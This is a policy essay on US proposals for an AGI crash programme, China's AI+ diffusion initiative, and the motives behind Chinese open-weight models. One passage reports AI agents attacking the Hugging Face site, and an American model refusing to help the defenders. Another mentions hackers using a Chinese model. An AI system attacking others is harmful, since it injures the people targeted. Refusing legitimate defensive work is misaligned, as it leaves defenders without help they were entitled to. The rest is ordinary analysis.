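# Would China copy a US crash programme to build AGI, or keep spreading AI through its economy?

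## The proposal for a US crash programme and China's possible answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Companies in both the United States and China say they are trying to build it. Since 2024, some Americans have wanted their government to drive this work through a crash programme, a state-led, centrally funded effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible. Their model is the Manhattan Project, which produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. China's government has so far mostly promoted in public the everyday use of AI in factories, hospitals, schools and offices. Chinese leaders have not yet had to decide whether to change course in response to an American crash programme, so any answer is an inference from what they do now and how they reacted to past American programmes.

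### The Commission's recommendation

The best-known proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that Congress created in October 2000 to report to it each year on how trade with China affects national security. The Commission can advise Congress but cannot spend money. The first of the 32 recommendations in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The Commission defined AGI as a system that would equal or surpass people in every cognitive domain and "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". This is stricter than the more common definition, under which a system as good as capable people at most mental work would count as AGI.

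The Washington Times (2024) called the wartime Manhattan Project a "crash project". The Commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch money and multiyear contracting powers for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but did not say how much money. Readers highlighted this passage in a forum thread, *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024). The commissioners also wanted the defence secretary to give the goods that AI developers need a "DX" rating, the highest priority in US defence procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill the rated orders before any others. Private companies would have kept doing the work, with public money and priority from suppliers, whereas in the 1940s the Army owned the main plants even where industrial contractors ran them. The plan would still have been a crash programme, because the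 government would have chosen the one goal and paid for speed.

The commissioners reasoned roughly that the first state to master a new technology can shift the balance of power, that AGI would be an unusually powerful technology, and that China is close enough to get there first. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who was then also a senior adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, made the historical argument to Reuters, saying that early movers in periods of rapid technological change had often gained on their rivals. To support the claim that China was close, the commissioners wrote that the two countries were "neck and neck". The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the phrase in full context, where it compares the countries across critical technologies in general, with the lead changing from one to the next.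 The phrase is therefore little evidence that China was racing for AGI.

Critics quickly pointed out this gap. Most of them already worried about the safety of advanced AI, and they called the evidence for a Chinese race thin. They also objected to racing itself, because a government in a hurry has reason to cut short the tests that would catch a dangerous system. Others added that a US programme would provoke China into the race that its backers assumed was already under way. Two years later, Congress has not enacted the recommendation.

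### What Washington has by December 2026

The federal government has done a good deal on AI since then, some of it under names that suggest a crash programme. The Genesis Mission of November 2025, which applies AI to scientific research, was described in language like that used for the Manhattan Project but did not have a single goal. The two newest arrangements date from the autumn of 2026 and deal mainly with safety.

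On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed a one-page White House accord. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign. The signatories agreed to monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check their controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee this work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that each company must find its own auditor and that the accord sets no common testing method. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials and signatories met again on 3 December to set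 deadlines. The companies are to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

The second arrangement is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials that Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, among three vice chairs. The members adopted a charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and have 120 days to send the president their recommendations, which are therefore due in the first half of February 2027. Their subjects include the risks that AI poses to finance, energy, water and farming, and the harm that too much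 regulation might do. Clayton's priority is incident reporting. He said in an interview, covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026), that the public wants to know that the government is making the laboratories deal with any harm they cause. The White House has disclosed no budget for the Force.

Neither arrangement fits the definition of a crash programme. The accord provides no public money and sets no technical goal, and its audits will, if anything, slow development. The Force can make recommendations and, at most, coordinate what other departments already do. It has no laboratory or contracts of its own, and its brief covers a dozen risks, whereas the Manhattan Project had a single weapon to build. Given who sits on the Force, its February recommendations could in principle include something larger, but the reported charter does not suggest that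 they will. A programme on the Commission's model would also need money from Congress, where the Democrats have just won majorities. Lori Trahan, a Democratic representative, has already complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

The Commission seems to have turned to other worries. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2026), published on 18 November, has a long chapter on Chinese control of the chain from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) lists the main items among the report's 30 recommendations, and an AGI programme is not one of them. The commissioners want security assessments and time-limited permits for Chinese open-weight models in sensitive American uses. (The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download it, run it on their own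 machines and adapt it.) The commissioners also want exporters of advanced AI chips to prove that sales to China do not reduce supply at home. A joint congressional report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) followed two days after the Commission's. Its first set of recommendations, headed "Build the American Alternative", calls for an open-weight model that can compete with the Chinese ones on price and performance.

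Both documents deal with Chinese models that American firms already use. That is a worry about diffusion, the spread of a technology's use across firms, public services and households. It differs from the worry of 2024, which was about who would build the most powerful system first.

### "Super intelligence" in two senses

"Superintelligence" now has two meanings. In the technical literature the term, usually written as one word, means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, a step beyond AGI. "Super Intelligence" has also been the US government's official name for AI of any kind since 29 September 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14434. The order requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the new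 term takes over the existing statutory definition, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives set by people. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also started work on a new federal definition, due within 60 days, but none appears to have been published by the 28 November deadline.

On 13 November the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office. Its head of AI spoke of "sovereign Super Intelligence" and military superiority in every domain, but The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the office's existing programmes and partnerships continue under the new name. The Justice Department had announced a Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November to stop foreign states and fraudsters from tampering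 with American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

These names no longer help anyone tell a real US crash programme from a renamed office, so outsiders would have to recognise a real one by its money, chips and chain of command. Taken literally, the names imply that Washington has already begun a large crash programme. China's leaders are unlikely to make that mistake, because officials in Beijing can read the executive orders.

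The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can equally mean "general-purpose AI", a system that handles many different tasks without being as good as people at most of them. When a Chinese document promotes 通用人工智能, only the surrounding text can show whether the goal is to match the human mind or merely to favour flexible models over narrow ones.

### Four possible answers

Suppose that Washington did launch a real crash programme. Beijing's options fall into four groups.

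1. Carry on as now. The government would keep to the AI+ initiative, the State Council's policy of August 2025 for putting AI to use across the economy and society by 2035. Chinese developers would go on releasing open-weight models, and a smaller effort would continue at the frontier, meaning the most capable models of the day and the work of training them.
2. Enlarge the frontier effort without centralising it. Several developers would get more chips, cheaper credit, more electricity and perhaps fewer regulatory delays. They would still compete with one another and choose their own goals.
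3. Copy the US programme. China would start a crash programme of its own with the same goal, AGI, under central funding and a single chain of command. Some writers call this mirroring.
4. Respond asymmetrically, which means by other means than building the same thing. Beijing might try to slow the American programme, for example, or press for international limits on it.

The options can overlap. An asymmetric response costs little next to a crash programme and could accompany any of the others, and a government that copied the US programme would probably not stop promoting AI in its factories. The choice between copying the programme and spreading AI through the economy is therefore about priority, and it matters most for compute, the processing power available for training and running AI models. A chip that is training a giant model cannot answer hospital clerks' questions at the same time.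 If China had chips to spare, it could do both at full strength, but the scarcer chips were, the more a crash programme would take from other users.

Enlarging the frontier effort and copying the US programme would look much alike from outside for some time, because both would bring more money and chips to frontier work. The difference is who sets the goal. China's leaders have a method for central direction that they call the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制), in which the state concentrates its own resources and those of companies and universities on a technical goal it has chosen. A copy would very probably use this method, but the method alone does not make a copy. A whole-nation drive for better chips, for example, has chips as its goal, even if they would later be very useful to AI developers.

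The Manhattan Project was secret, and a Chinese programme with military aims might be too, so silence from Beijing would be weak evidence that China had not copied the US programme. Unexplained movements of leading researchers or large numbers of chips out of commercial companies would be more informative.

### How Chinese policy documents rank

Much of the public evidence about Beijing's choice consists of policy documents, which differ in weight. The five-year plan ranks highest. The Communist Party's Central Committee adopts proposals for it, the State Council (China's cabinet) drafts an outline from them, and the National People's Congress, the legislature, approves the outline. The current plan covers 2026 to 2030. Some of its numerical targets are "binding" (约束性), which means that officials answer for meeting them, while others are "expected" (预期性) and express what the government hopes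 the market will deliver. Next come the guidelines that the Central Committee and the State Council issue jointly, which commit both Party and government bodies. The opinions (意见) that the State Council issues on its own, including the AI+ initiative, rank below these. Ministries and provinces must act on an opinion through their own plans, but it is not a statute, courts do not enforce it against companies, and it seldom carries a budget. The ministry and provincial plans rank lowest and bind only the bodies under the ministry or province concerned, yet they contain most of the concrete projects, subsidies and deadlines. They also need the most discounting, because provincial officials depend on their superiors for promotion and so have a strong incentive to promise generously. An explicit AGI target in the five-year plan would therefore be strong evidence of a change of course, while the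 same target in one province's action plan would be weak evidence, though a province might well be the first to spend money on it.

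## How the AI+ initiative spreads AI through the Chinese economy

If Beijing kept to its current course, it would mainly be continuing the AI+ initiative. The name stands for "AI plus a sector", as in AI plus manufacturing or AI plus healthcare. It copies the name of Internet+, a 2015 campaign that brought traditional businesses onto online platforms. China's leaders launched AI+ in December 2024 at the Central Economic Work Conference, the yearly meeting at which they set economic priorities, and for eight months it was mostly a slogan. The State Council then gave the details in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), a set of opinions known as Document No. 11, dated 21 August 2025 and published five days later.

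### What the opinions ask for

The State Council aims to merge AI "broadly and deeply" with six fields by 2027 and to raise adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users) above 70%. By 2030, it wants adoption to exceed 90% and what it calls the intelligent economy to be a major source of growth. By 2035, it wants China to have "fully entered" a new stage of intelligent economy and society, but it sets no numerical target for that goal.

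The six fields are science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. They cover crop breeding, virtual teachers, assisted diagnosis, companionship for the elderly, flood and accident warnings, tenders for public contracts and research methods in philosophy. Under global cooperation, the State Council promises to help poorer countries build up their own AI and backs the United Nations as the main forum for AI governance. Almost anyone running an AI project in China can claim that it belongs to one of these fields, which affects how officials use the list.

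Eight further points deal with what AI needs in order to spread:

- **Models.** The government supports basic theory, several competing technical routes, and cheaper ways to train and run models. It sets no level of capability that a Chinese model must reach and no date for reaching one.
- **Compute.** Developers are to improve Chinese AI chips and the software around them, and engineers are to make very large computing clusters work. A national scheme called East-West Compute Transfer puts data centres in western China, where land and electricity are cheap. Cloud providers should sell standardised computing that small users can afford.
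- **Data.** Agencies are to build datasets for particular applications, adapt copyright and data-ownership rules to AI, and release copyrighted material that public money paid for.
- **Open source.** Universities may count open-source contributions towards students' credits and teachers' evaluations. Open models suit a policy of diffusion, whatever a developer's own reasons for releasing them, because a small firm can adapt one without negotiating with the company that trained it.

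The remaining points cover pilot sites, talent, finance and security. Better chips and very large clusters would help a laboratory racing for AGI as much as a hospital chain, so the compute items fit either course. The rest of the text is mostly about putting AI to use. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, observes in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that the State Council does not present AGI as the source of the changes it wants and gives frontier development little attention. He grants that the public emphasis on applications could hide a larger AGI effort, but he thinks applications are probably the Party's priority because the campaign directs scarce money, chips, talent and official energy towards them.

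The opinions contain no budget, but they promise more fiscal support and "patient capital", meaning money from investors who can wait years for a return. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, is to coordinate the work and, according to Sheehan, also wrote the text.

### How the policy reaches a factory

Sheehan describes policies of this type as a "call and response". The leadership names a technology as a priority, and officials, companies, investors and universities then look for ways to act on it. Officials who respond can expect better performance reviews and faster promotion. Private investors have tended to follow, because sectors that Beijing names usually get subsidies and easier permits.

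The response to the 2017 national AI plan is an example of this. In 2018, Sheehan collected projects that local bodies had announced. A development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan (then about $1.3 billion) into an AI venture fund and gave 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each company that moved there. A police branch in Beijing spent 2.75 million yuan on software to track people through security cameras. Sheehan thinks many such projects were plainly wasteful, but that the campaign as a whole sped up the industry's growth. He admits that nobody can fully separate its effect from growth that would have happened anyway.

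Ministries respond to the initiative with sector plans. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the plan for manufacturing, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. The ministries want three to five general-purpose large models used extensively in manufacturing by the end of 2027, along with specialised models for every industrial sector. They also want 1,000 high-level industrial agents, 100 good industrial datasets and 500 typical uses that other firms can copy. They will select 1,000 "benchmark" enterprises as examples, and hope for two or three companies with global influence over an AI ecosystem.

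Most of these goals are counts of things that officials can commission, certify and report to their superiors. They are therefore easier to meet than a 70% adoption rate, but meeting them would be weaker evidence that AI has spread through the economy. China has roughly half a million industrial firms large enough for its statisticians to survey individually, so 1,000 benchmark enterprises would be about 0.2% of them. The ministries are paying for demonstrations in the hope that other firms will imitate them.

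A steel mill that wants to use AI to find surface defects in its plate needs labelled images of good and bad steel in a form that a model can learn from. To help with this, the State Administration for Market Regulation has issued three steel-industry guidelines, on datasets and on how to grade the maturity of large models, according to ChinaTechNews' *National 'AI Plus Software' Blueprint Promoted as China's State Council Accelerates Integration* (2026). The mill or a software supplier can then adapt a general model to the images. Some cities, including Shanghai, help pay for training with compute vouchers, which firms spend on rented processing power. Before the system goes onto the production line, engineers can try it at a national pilot base, a shared site where developers test laboratory software under real industrial conditions. If it works, the government may promote the mill as a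 benchmark. Diffusion then depends on whether other mills decide to copy it at their own expense, which is the step the state controls least.

The industry ministry seems aware that a factory cannot adopt AI all at once. At a press conference on 20 October 2026, covered in etnet's *工信部：正研究起草新一代智能製造相關政策措施，加快推動AI與製造業深度融合* (2026), officials sorted smart factories into four tiers. Plants in the two lower tiers are to get their digital records and networks in order while they extend their use of AI, and those in the two upper tiers are to experiment with new kinds of factory. The ministry wants to proceed steadily with agents that act on industrial equipment and promote each one only after it has matured.

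Provinces and cities also carry out the initiative locally, from very different starting points. Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou have the software companies, Shenzhen has the hardware, and Guangdong has the factories, whereas Shenyang, in the industrial north-east, was due to begin in October with training programmes for workers. A sector plan can therefore produce working systems in one province and little in another.

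Some of what officials do to spread AI costs almost nothing, such as signalling that the government approves of its use. Sheehan calls this "policy as permission". A hospital director or mayor who tries an AI system can cite the State Council's support if the trial fails, and a judge deciding whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books can see which way the government leans. Sheehan thinks looser data rules might matter far more than course credit for open-source work, another cheap measure in the opinions.

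### The documents of October 2026

The Party's Central Committee called for full implementation of AI+ in October 2025, in its proposals for the current five-year plan. It repeated the call on 9 October 2026, when it and the State Council jointly issued guidelines on "new quality productive forces", Xi Jinping's term, in use since 2023, for growth that comes from technology and higher productivity. The National Law Review's *China Issues Opinion on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) reports an NDRC official's explanation that the 19 measures in the guidelines turn Xi's statements on the subject into tasks for the five-year plan period. AI+ is the tenth measure, though some headlines gave it the most prominence, including that of 华尔街见闻's *中共中央、国务院：部署19项重点举措，全面实施“人工智能+”行动*, which reprints most of the Chinese text. In this measure the leaders call for AI to transform traditional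 industries, and for faster use of connected electric cars, AI phones and computers, and humanoid robots. They also call for breakthroughs in basic theory and core technologies and for a better supply of compute, algorithms and data.

In these guidelines, the leaders apply the new whole-nation system to key manufacturing supply chains, in a separate measure on core technologies, but not to AI+. This is weak evidence about AGI, because the fields covered are broad. But it suggests that in October the leadership still saw AI in the economy as something to promote through many ministries and companies, and reserved central direction for gaps in industrial supply.

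The guidelines also warn officials against blind investment and "swarm-like" rushes into high technology, and threaten to hold them accountable for major losses, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). This threat weakens the political cover that Sheehan described. In Document No. 11, the State Council had asked for more tolerance of failed trials. Together, the two documents give a mayor reason to approve a cheap pilot in a hospital and to hesitate over a large local AI fund.

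A week later, on 16 October, Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting on the progress of AI+. The ministers concluded that China should use practical applications to drive technical innovation, given its complete industrial system, many settings for use and engineering strength. In National Business Daily's *再提“人工智能+”！国务院最新部署* (2026), Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee of the industry ministry, said that China should put its limited resources where they quickly produce value and data, rather than focus on pure theory and a contest over model size. This was Pan's own view. The ministers did not go that far, and also called for work on core technology and algorithms.

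More sector plans followed within days. Xinhua's *China unveils new measures to boost technology-driven innovation in commerce* (2026) reported on 19 October that nine departments led by the commerce ministry had published 18 measures, ranging from AI in product design to care for the elderly. The industry ministry's AI + Software plan of 20 October aims to have AI development platforms in more than 20,000 large software companies by 2028, along with 100 flagship agent applications. On 21 October the general offices of the Party and the State Council issued opinions that told officials to let companies lead national research projects with a clear industrial use, as quoted in etnet's *中辦、國辦：全面實施「人工智能+」行動，推動人工智能全方位賦能千行百業* (2026).

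Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026), dated 23 October, reports 18 tasks that the State Council's General Office has set to create jobs through AI and limit the losses it causes. Some of them would slow the spread of AI if officials took them seriously. Rai's *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* (2026) lists an "unemployment buffer period", during which a company that brings in AI on a large scale would warn the affected staff and help them retrain or move. Authorities are also to be cautious about the scale and pace of AI in labour-intensive industries, and to favour its use in jobs that are dangerous or hard to fill. Companies are only encouraged to adopt the buffer period. Still, the State Council had given the danger to employment a single sentence in August 2025, and fourteen months later it issued a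 separate plan to address it.

All of this came within four weeks of the White House accord on "Super Intelligence". The documents show that Beijing was extending its adoption policy in the same autumn that Washington was talking about superhuman machines. They were not a response to the accord, because documents of this rank take months to draft.

### Why a government might put adoption first

China's best models trail the American ones by about half a year, according to the experts VandeHei (2026) consulted for *Inside China's mind on AI*, though he adds that nobody can measure the gap reliably. The best-known argument against spending everything on catching up comes from the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024).

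Ding argues that the country that gains most from a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, is the one where adoption spreads furthest, which need not be the one that led in invention. These technologies can be used by firms in nearly every sector and keep improving for decades, but they raise productivity only after ordinary firms have reorganised their work and trained people to use them. Ding thinks a common account of how technology changes the balance of power misses this. In that account, a country invents the products of a new industry, dominates the industry while profits are high, and turns its lead into power.

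Ding's cases are the three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, the most prominent science of the time. But the United States overtook the other powers in productivity because machine tools and the manufacture of interchangeable parts spread through one American industry after another. Japan captured much of the world market for consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s, but it never overtook the United States in productivity, whose firms used computers more widely. Ding attributes the difference largely to skills. He argues that a country needs many competent engineers, and institutions that connect them to industry, more than it needs a few geniuses.

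This could favour a country that is behind. Suppose, for example, that the best AI model raises a firm's productivity by 10%, and a model half a year older raises it by 8%. If a fifth of firms in the leading country use the best model, average productivity there rises by 2%. If half the firms in the other country use the older model, the average there rises by 4%. The follower also avoids the cost of being first, provided it can keep obtaining or reproducing the leader's techniques after a short delay.

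China's circumstances also favour spreading AI through its economy. Its government can steer hospitals, schools and state-owned companies more directly than Washington can. VandeHei notes that China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and that its population is ageing and shrinking, which makes labour-replacing machines more attractive. American export controls also restrict its supply of advanced chips, so spending on the use of existing models may well bring a surer return than spending on a giant training run.

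The argument depends on AI being like electricity, whose benefits depend on wide adoption. A single system that could do the work of thousands of researchers, or give one army a decisive advantage, would benefit its owner without spreading through the economy, as the atomic bomb did. The American commissioners who asked for a crash programme in 2024 assumed that AGI would be such a system. A government that accepts Ding's view of AI has little reason to copy that programme, but it would have a strong reason if it came to believe the commissioners.

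Ding does not think China is good at diffusion. *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) measures countries' ability to invent separately from their ability to spread inventions, and finds that China ranks much lower on the second. He thinks analysts who count patents, papers and research budgets therefore overrate China's long-run prospects, as earlier analysts overrated the Soviet Union's. Beijing's policy can be read as an attempt to fix this weakness, but a government with a poor record of spreading technology may fail again.

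Sheehan rejects this view of China's record. He argues that over about twenty years China has moved up the world's production chains largely by spreading technology, from better factory equipment to mobile payments and the first wave of AI. He also has doubts about AI+, but they concern the current state of the economy. If Ding is right, the obstacle is institutions and skills that take a generation to change, while on Sheehan's account a recovery in public finance and investment would remove much of it.

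### What the 70% target measures

In the Chinese text of the opinions, the State Council set a target 普及率 of over 70%, then over 90%, for "新一代智能终端、智能体等应用", roughly "applications such as new-generation smart devices and agents". 普及率 is the ordinary statistical word for how widespread something is, as in the share of people who use the internet, but the State Council did not say what the 70% is a share of. American accounts often overstate these targets. VandeHei, for example, writes that Beijing means to integrate AI across 90% of the economy by 2030, a goal the State Council never set.

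The 70% rate could be a share of people, households, firms, or devices in use. 中国电子报 (2025), a trade newspaper for the electronics industry, counts connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment among the devices, and treats 70% as an optimistic estimate. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the rate applies to the six fields or to the whole economy. Their answers differed, and most said the wording leaves this unclear. He considers the targets nearly impossible to reach and impossible to measure, and concludes that they are symbolic.

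The target's difficulty depends on how officials interpret it. If devices count, much of the adoption will happen by itself, since people replace their phones every few years and new ones come with AI features. A farmer would count as an adopter even if he never opened the assistant on his phone. If the target means that 70% of firms have agents doing a real part of their work by the end of next year, it looks out of reach. No interpretation covers whether a firm has changed the way it works and produces more as a result, which is what matters to Ding's argument.

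The easiest way to measure AI's spread is to count its users. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body that surveys residents by telephone, put the number of people using generative AI (chatbots and tools that make text or images) at 515 million in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population. The survey is a useful baseline because it came two months before the opinions. However, it relies on self-reported use, and it counts a student who asks a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who works with one all day.

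The official numbers for 2026 mostly measure the supply of AI. Yicai's *深化拓展“人工智能+”，国常会最新部署* (2026) quotes the industry ministry's latest totals: a core AI industry worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $179 billion), over 6,600 AI companies, and 2,592 exaflops of computing for AI (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second). These totals don't show how many factories have bought AI or how much of the computing capacity is in use. The policy's main numerical target is an adoption rate, but the published account of the State Council's progress review in October, fourteen months after the policy began, doesn't give one.

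There is less evidence about firms, and it is less favourable. State-owned companies and local governments rushed to install models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in early 2025. A few months later ChinAI, Ding's newsletter, carried an assessment that called the adoption "shallow, narrow, and slow". The assessment predates the detailed plan for AI+, so it is better evidence of the habit of announcing adoption than of what the plan has achieved since.

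### Whether the policy can work

The most pessimistic forecast came a week after the opinions, when Scott Singer, also at the Carnegie Endowment, predicted in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy* (2025) that the plan would not work. He accepts that the same approach succeeded in the 2010s, when Beijing signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors paid for it, and some ventures did very well though many failed. But investors were then creating an average of 238 new venture funds a year, and China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups rose from 11% in 2016 to 48% in 2017. In early 2025 venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups was nearly 50% lower than a year before, and in the second quarter it came to $4.7 billion, the lowest for a decade.

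Singer's other reason is that AI needs more adaptation than mobile payments and food delivery did. Those services already worked when Chinese companies spread them, so the companies could spend their money on winning customers. A hospital chatbot has to be fitted to medical routines, regulations and existing records, which takes months or years of paid development before investors see a return. Venture capital has grown cautious at a time when this work needs patient investors, and local governments have too much debt to take their place.

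Sheehan reports that private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 974 deals in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 510 deals in 2024. He says government revenue fell from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, mainly because local governments earn less from selling land. He also blames a loss of trust among investors, whom the state now wants back after several years of punishing the technology companies they funded.

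He accepts some of the optimists' arguments. The richest cities and provinces, where AI+ would start anyway, still have money. Investors may have been waiting for a clear signal from the top, which they now have. And no other country has robot makers working so close to so many factories. But he leans towards the pessimists. If China does spread AI quickly over five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, he expects the reasons to be an economic recovery, cheaper ways of fitting AI into a business, and the persistence of Chinese entrepreneurs.

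Both forecasts rest on funding data from 2025, and some things have changed since. In October 2026 the leadership threatened officials over "swarm-like" investment, which suggests that at least some money was reaching high technology, although the warning covers every advanced industry and may concern local government funds more than venture capital. The same guidelines promise more long-term capital for young technology companies, so Beijing evidently sees the shortage that Singer described. His point about the cost of fitting AI into a workplace has held up better, judging by the industry ministry's caution about agents in factories. Sheehan expects policies like AI+ to have most of their effect in about two years, which for AI+ means by roughly August 2027.

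## Why Chinese developers release open models and what could stop them

A hospital or steel mill that joins the AI+ initiative needs a model it can afford and adapt, and Chinese companies have released several for free. The benefit to users is clear, but it is less obvious why a company would pay to train a model and then let everyone, including its competitors, download it.

### What a company gains and gives up

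When a company publishes a model's weights, outsiders can see the parameters and the architecture, but the training data, the methods for preparing it and the training code stay private (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). Other companies can run and alter the model, but they cannot easily repeat the work that produced it.

The main gain from releasing a model openly is users whom the company could not otherwise reach. A foreign bank that would never send customer records to a server in China can run a Chinese model on its own machines. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists control over data and operating costs among the attractions for businesses. The developer also cannot refuse a request from someone who runs the model independently. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American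 site where developers share models. An American model refused to help with the defence, so the defenders used GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, recounts this in her part of *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* by Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), a set of reports on the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

American export controls make openness even more useful. A company with few advanced chips cannot serve millions of foreigners from its own data centres, but people who download the model run it on their own chips. They also find faults, adapt the model to new languages and hardware, and publish improvements that the company can use in its next version. Engineers like to work on products that other engineers know, so a famous open model helps with hiring. A company that rents out computing power, as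 Alibaba does, can hope that people who start with a free model will later pay to run it on the company's servers.

A developer that releases a model under a permissive licence gives up revenue, because any hosting firm can sell access to the model without paying the developer. Chinese laboratories have had less revenue to lose than American ones. Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society, a New York institute, reports that Chinese customers pay for AI that makes video but pay little for text and general assistants. A growing share of the laboratories' income comes from abroad, so open models also serve as marketing by making the laboratories better known among foreign developers.

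This bargain gets worse as models improve. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the Shanghai conference, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains that observers doubt Chinese companies can keep releasing open models because larger models cost more to train, which makes paid access more tempting, and more powerful models are riskier to release. A company cannot recall weights once others have copied them. Alibaba has begun to close some of its models, which laboratory leaders whom Graylin met in July called a business decision.

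### DeepSeek from R1 to V4

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that grew out of a hedge fund, is an example of how the bargain works. On 20 January 2025 it published R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. It used the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell the work, and it allowed others to train their own models on R1's answers. DeepSeek also sold access to R1 on its own servers for $2.19 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI was then charging $60 for o1, a comparable model, or about 27 times as much. DeepSeek had trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules.

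Within ten days Microsoft and Amazon were offering R1 to their cloud customers, and the licence let them do so without paying DeepSeek. Chinese local governments and state-owned companies also adopted it quickly. In October 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's Bloomberg article *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

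DeepSeek continued the policy with its V4 models in 2026. *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, describes the company's models as widely available and mostly free to use. An October update, V4.1-Flash-1017, lowered the cost of use again, according to *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* in Global Times, a state newspaper.

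In *Q&A with Hao Chen*, an interview with a Harvard researcher on Chinese industrial policy, Chen says that DeepSeek optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips and did not train it on Nvidia hardware. The training claim needs caution, because Graylin heard in Shanghai that Chinese laboratories still train their frontier models largely on Nvidia Blackwell chips, which they use through partners abroad. Practitioners told him that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind. Running a finished model on Ascend is much easier than training one there, so the two accounts agree at least that V4 can reach users without American hardware.

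DeepSeek's finances do not explain why it releases open models. Graylin writes that it is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model. Investors value it as a national champion and expect the state to support it. It still intends to keep its models open. In another sign of the state's interest in the company, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that leading AI specialists at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need official approval before they travel abroad.

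### How far the open models lag

Free models attract users only if they are nearly as good as the paid ones. Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI capabilities, estimated that open models lagged closed ones by about four months in 2026. The German broadcaster DW (2026) similarly describes China as a few months behind the United States, down from as much as five years.

Measures of this kind count the time between the best closed model first reaching a certain score and an open model matching it. A four-month lag therefore means a larger difference in ability when the best models are improving quickly. These measures compare only models that outsiders can test, so they leave out any that companies have not released publicly. Anthropic, for example, gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model.

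The gap between open and closed models differs from the gap between China and the United States, because some open models are American and Alibaba, a Chinese company, also has closed models.

A short lag is also weak evidence that the follower could lead. In their joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partners found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Beijing rejects the accusation. If it is even partly right, some of the four-month lag is the time it takes to copy an advance, and copying would stop helping once the Chinese models drew level. American companies are also trying to make distillation harder. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, describes changes by Anthropic that stop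 users from editing a conversation's history to extract the model's reasoning.

### What the state wants from openness

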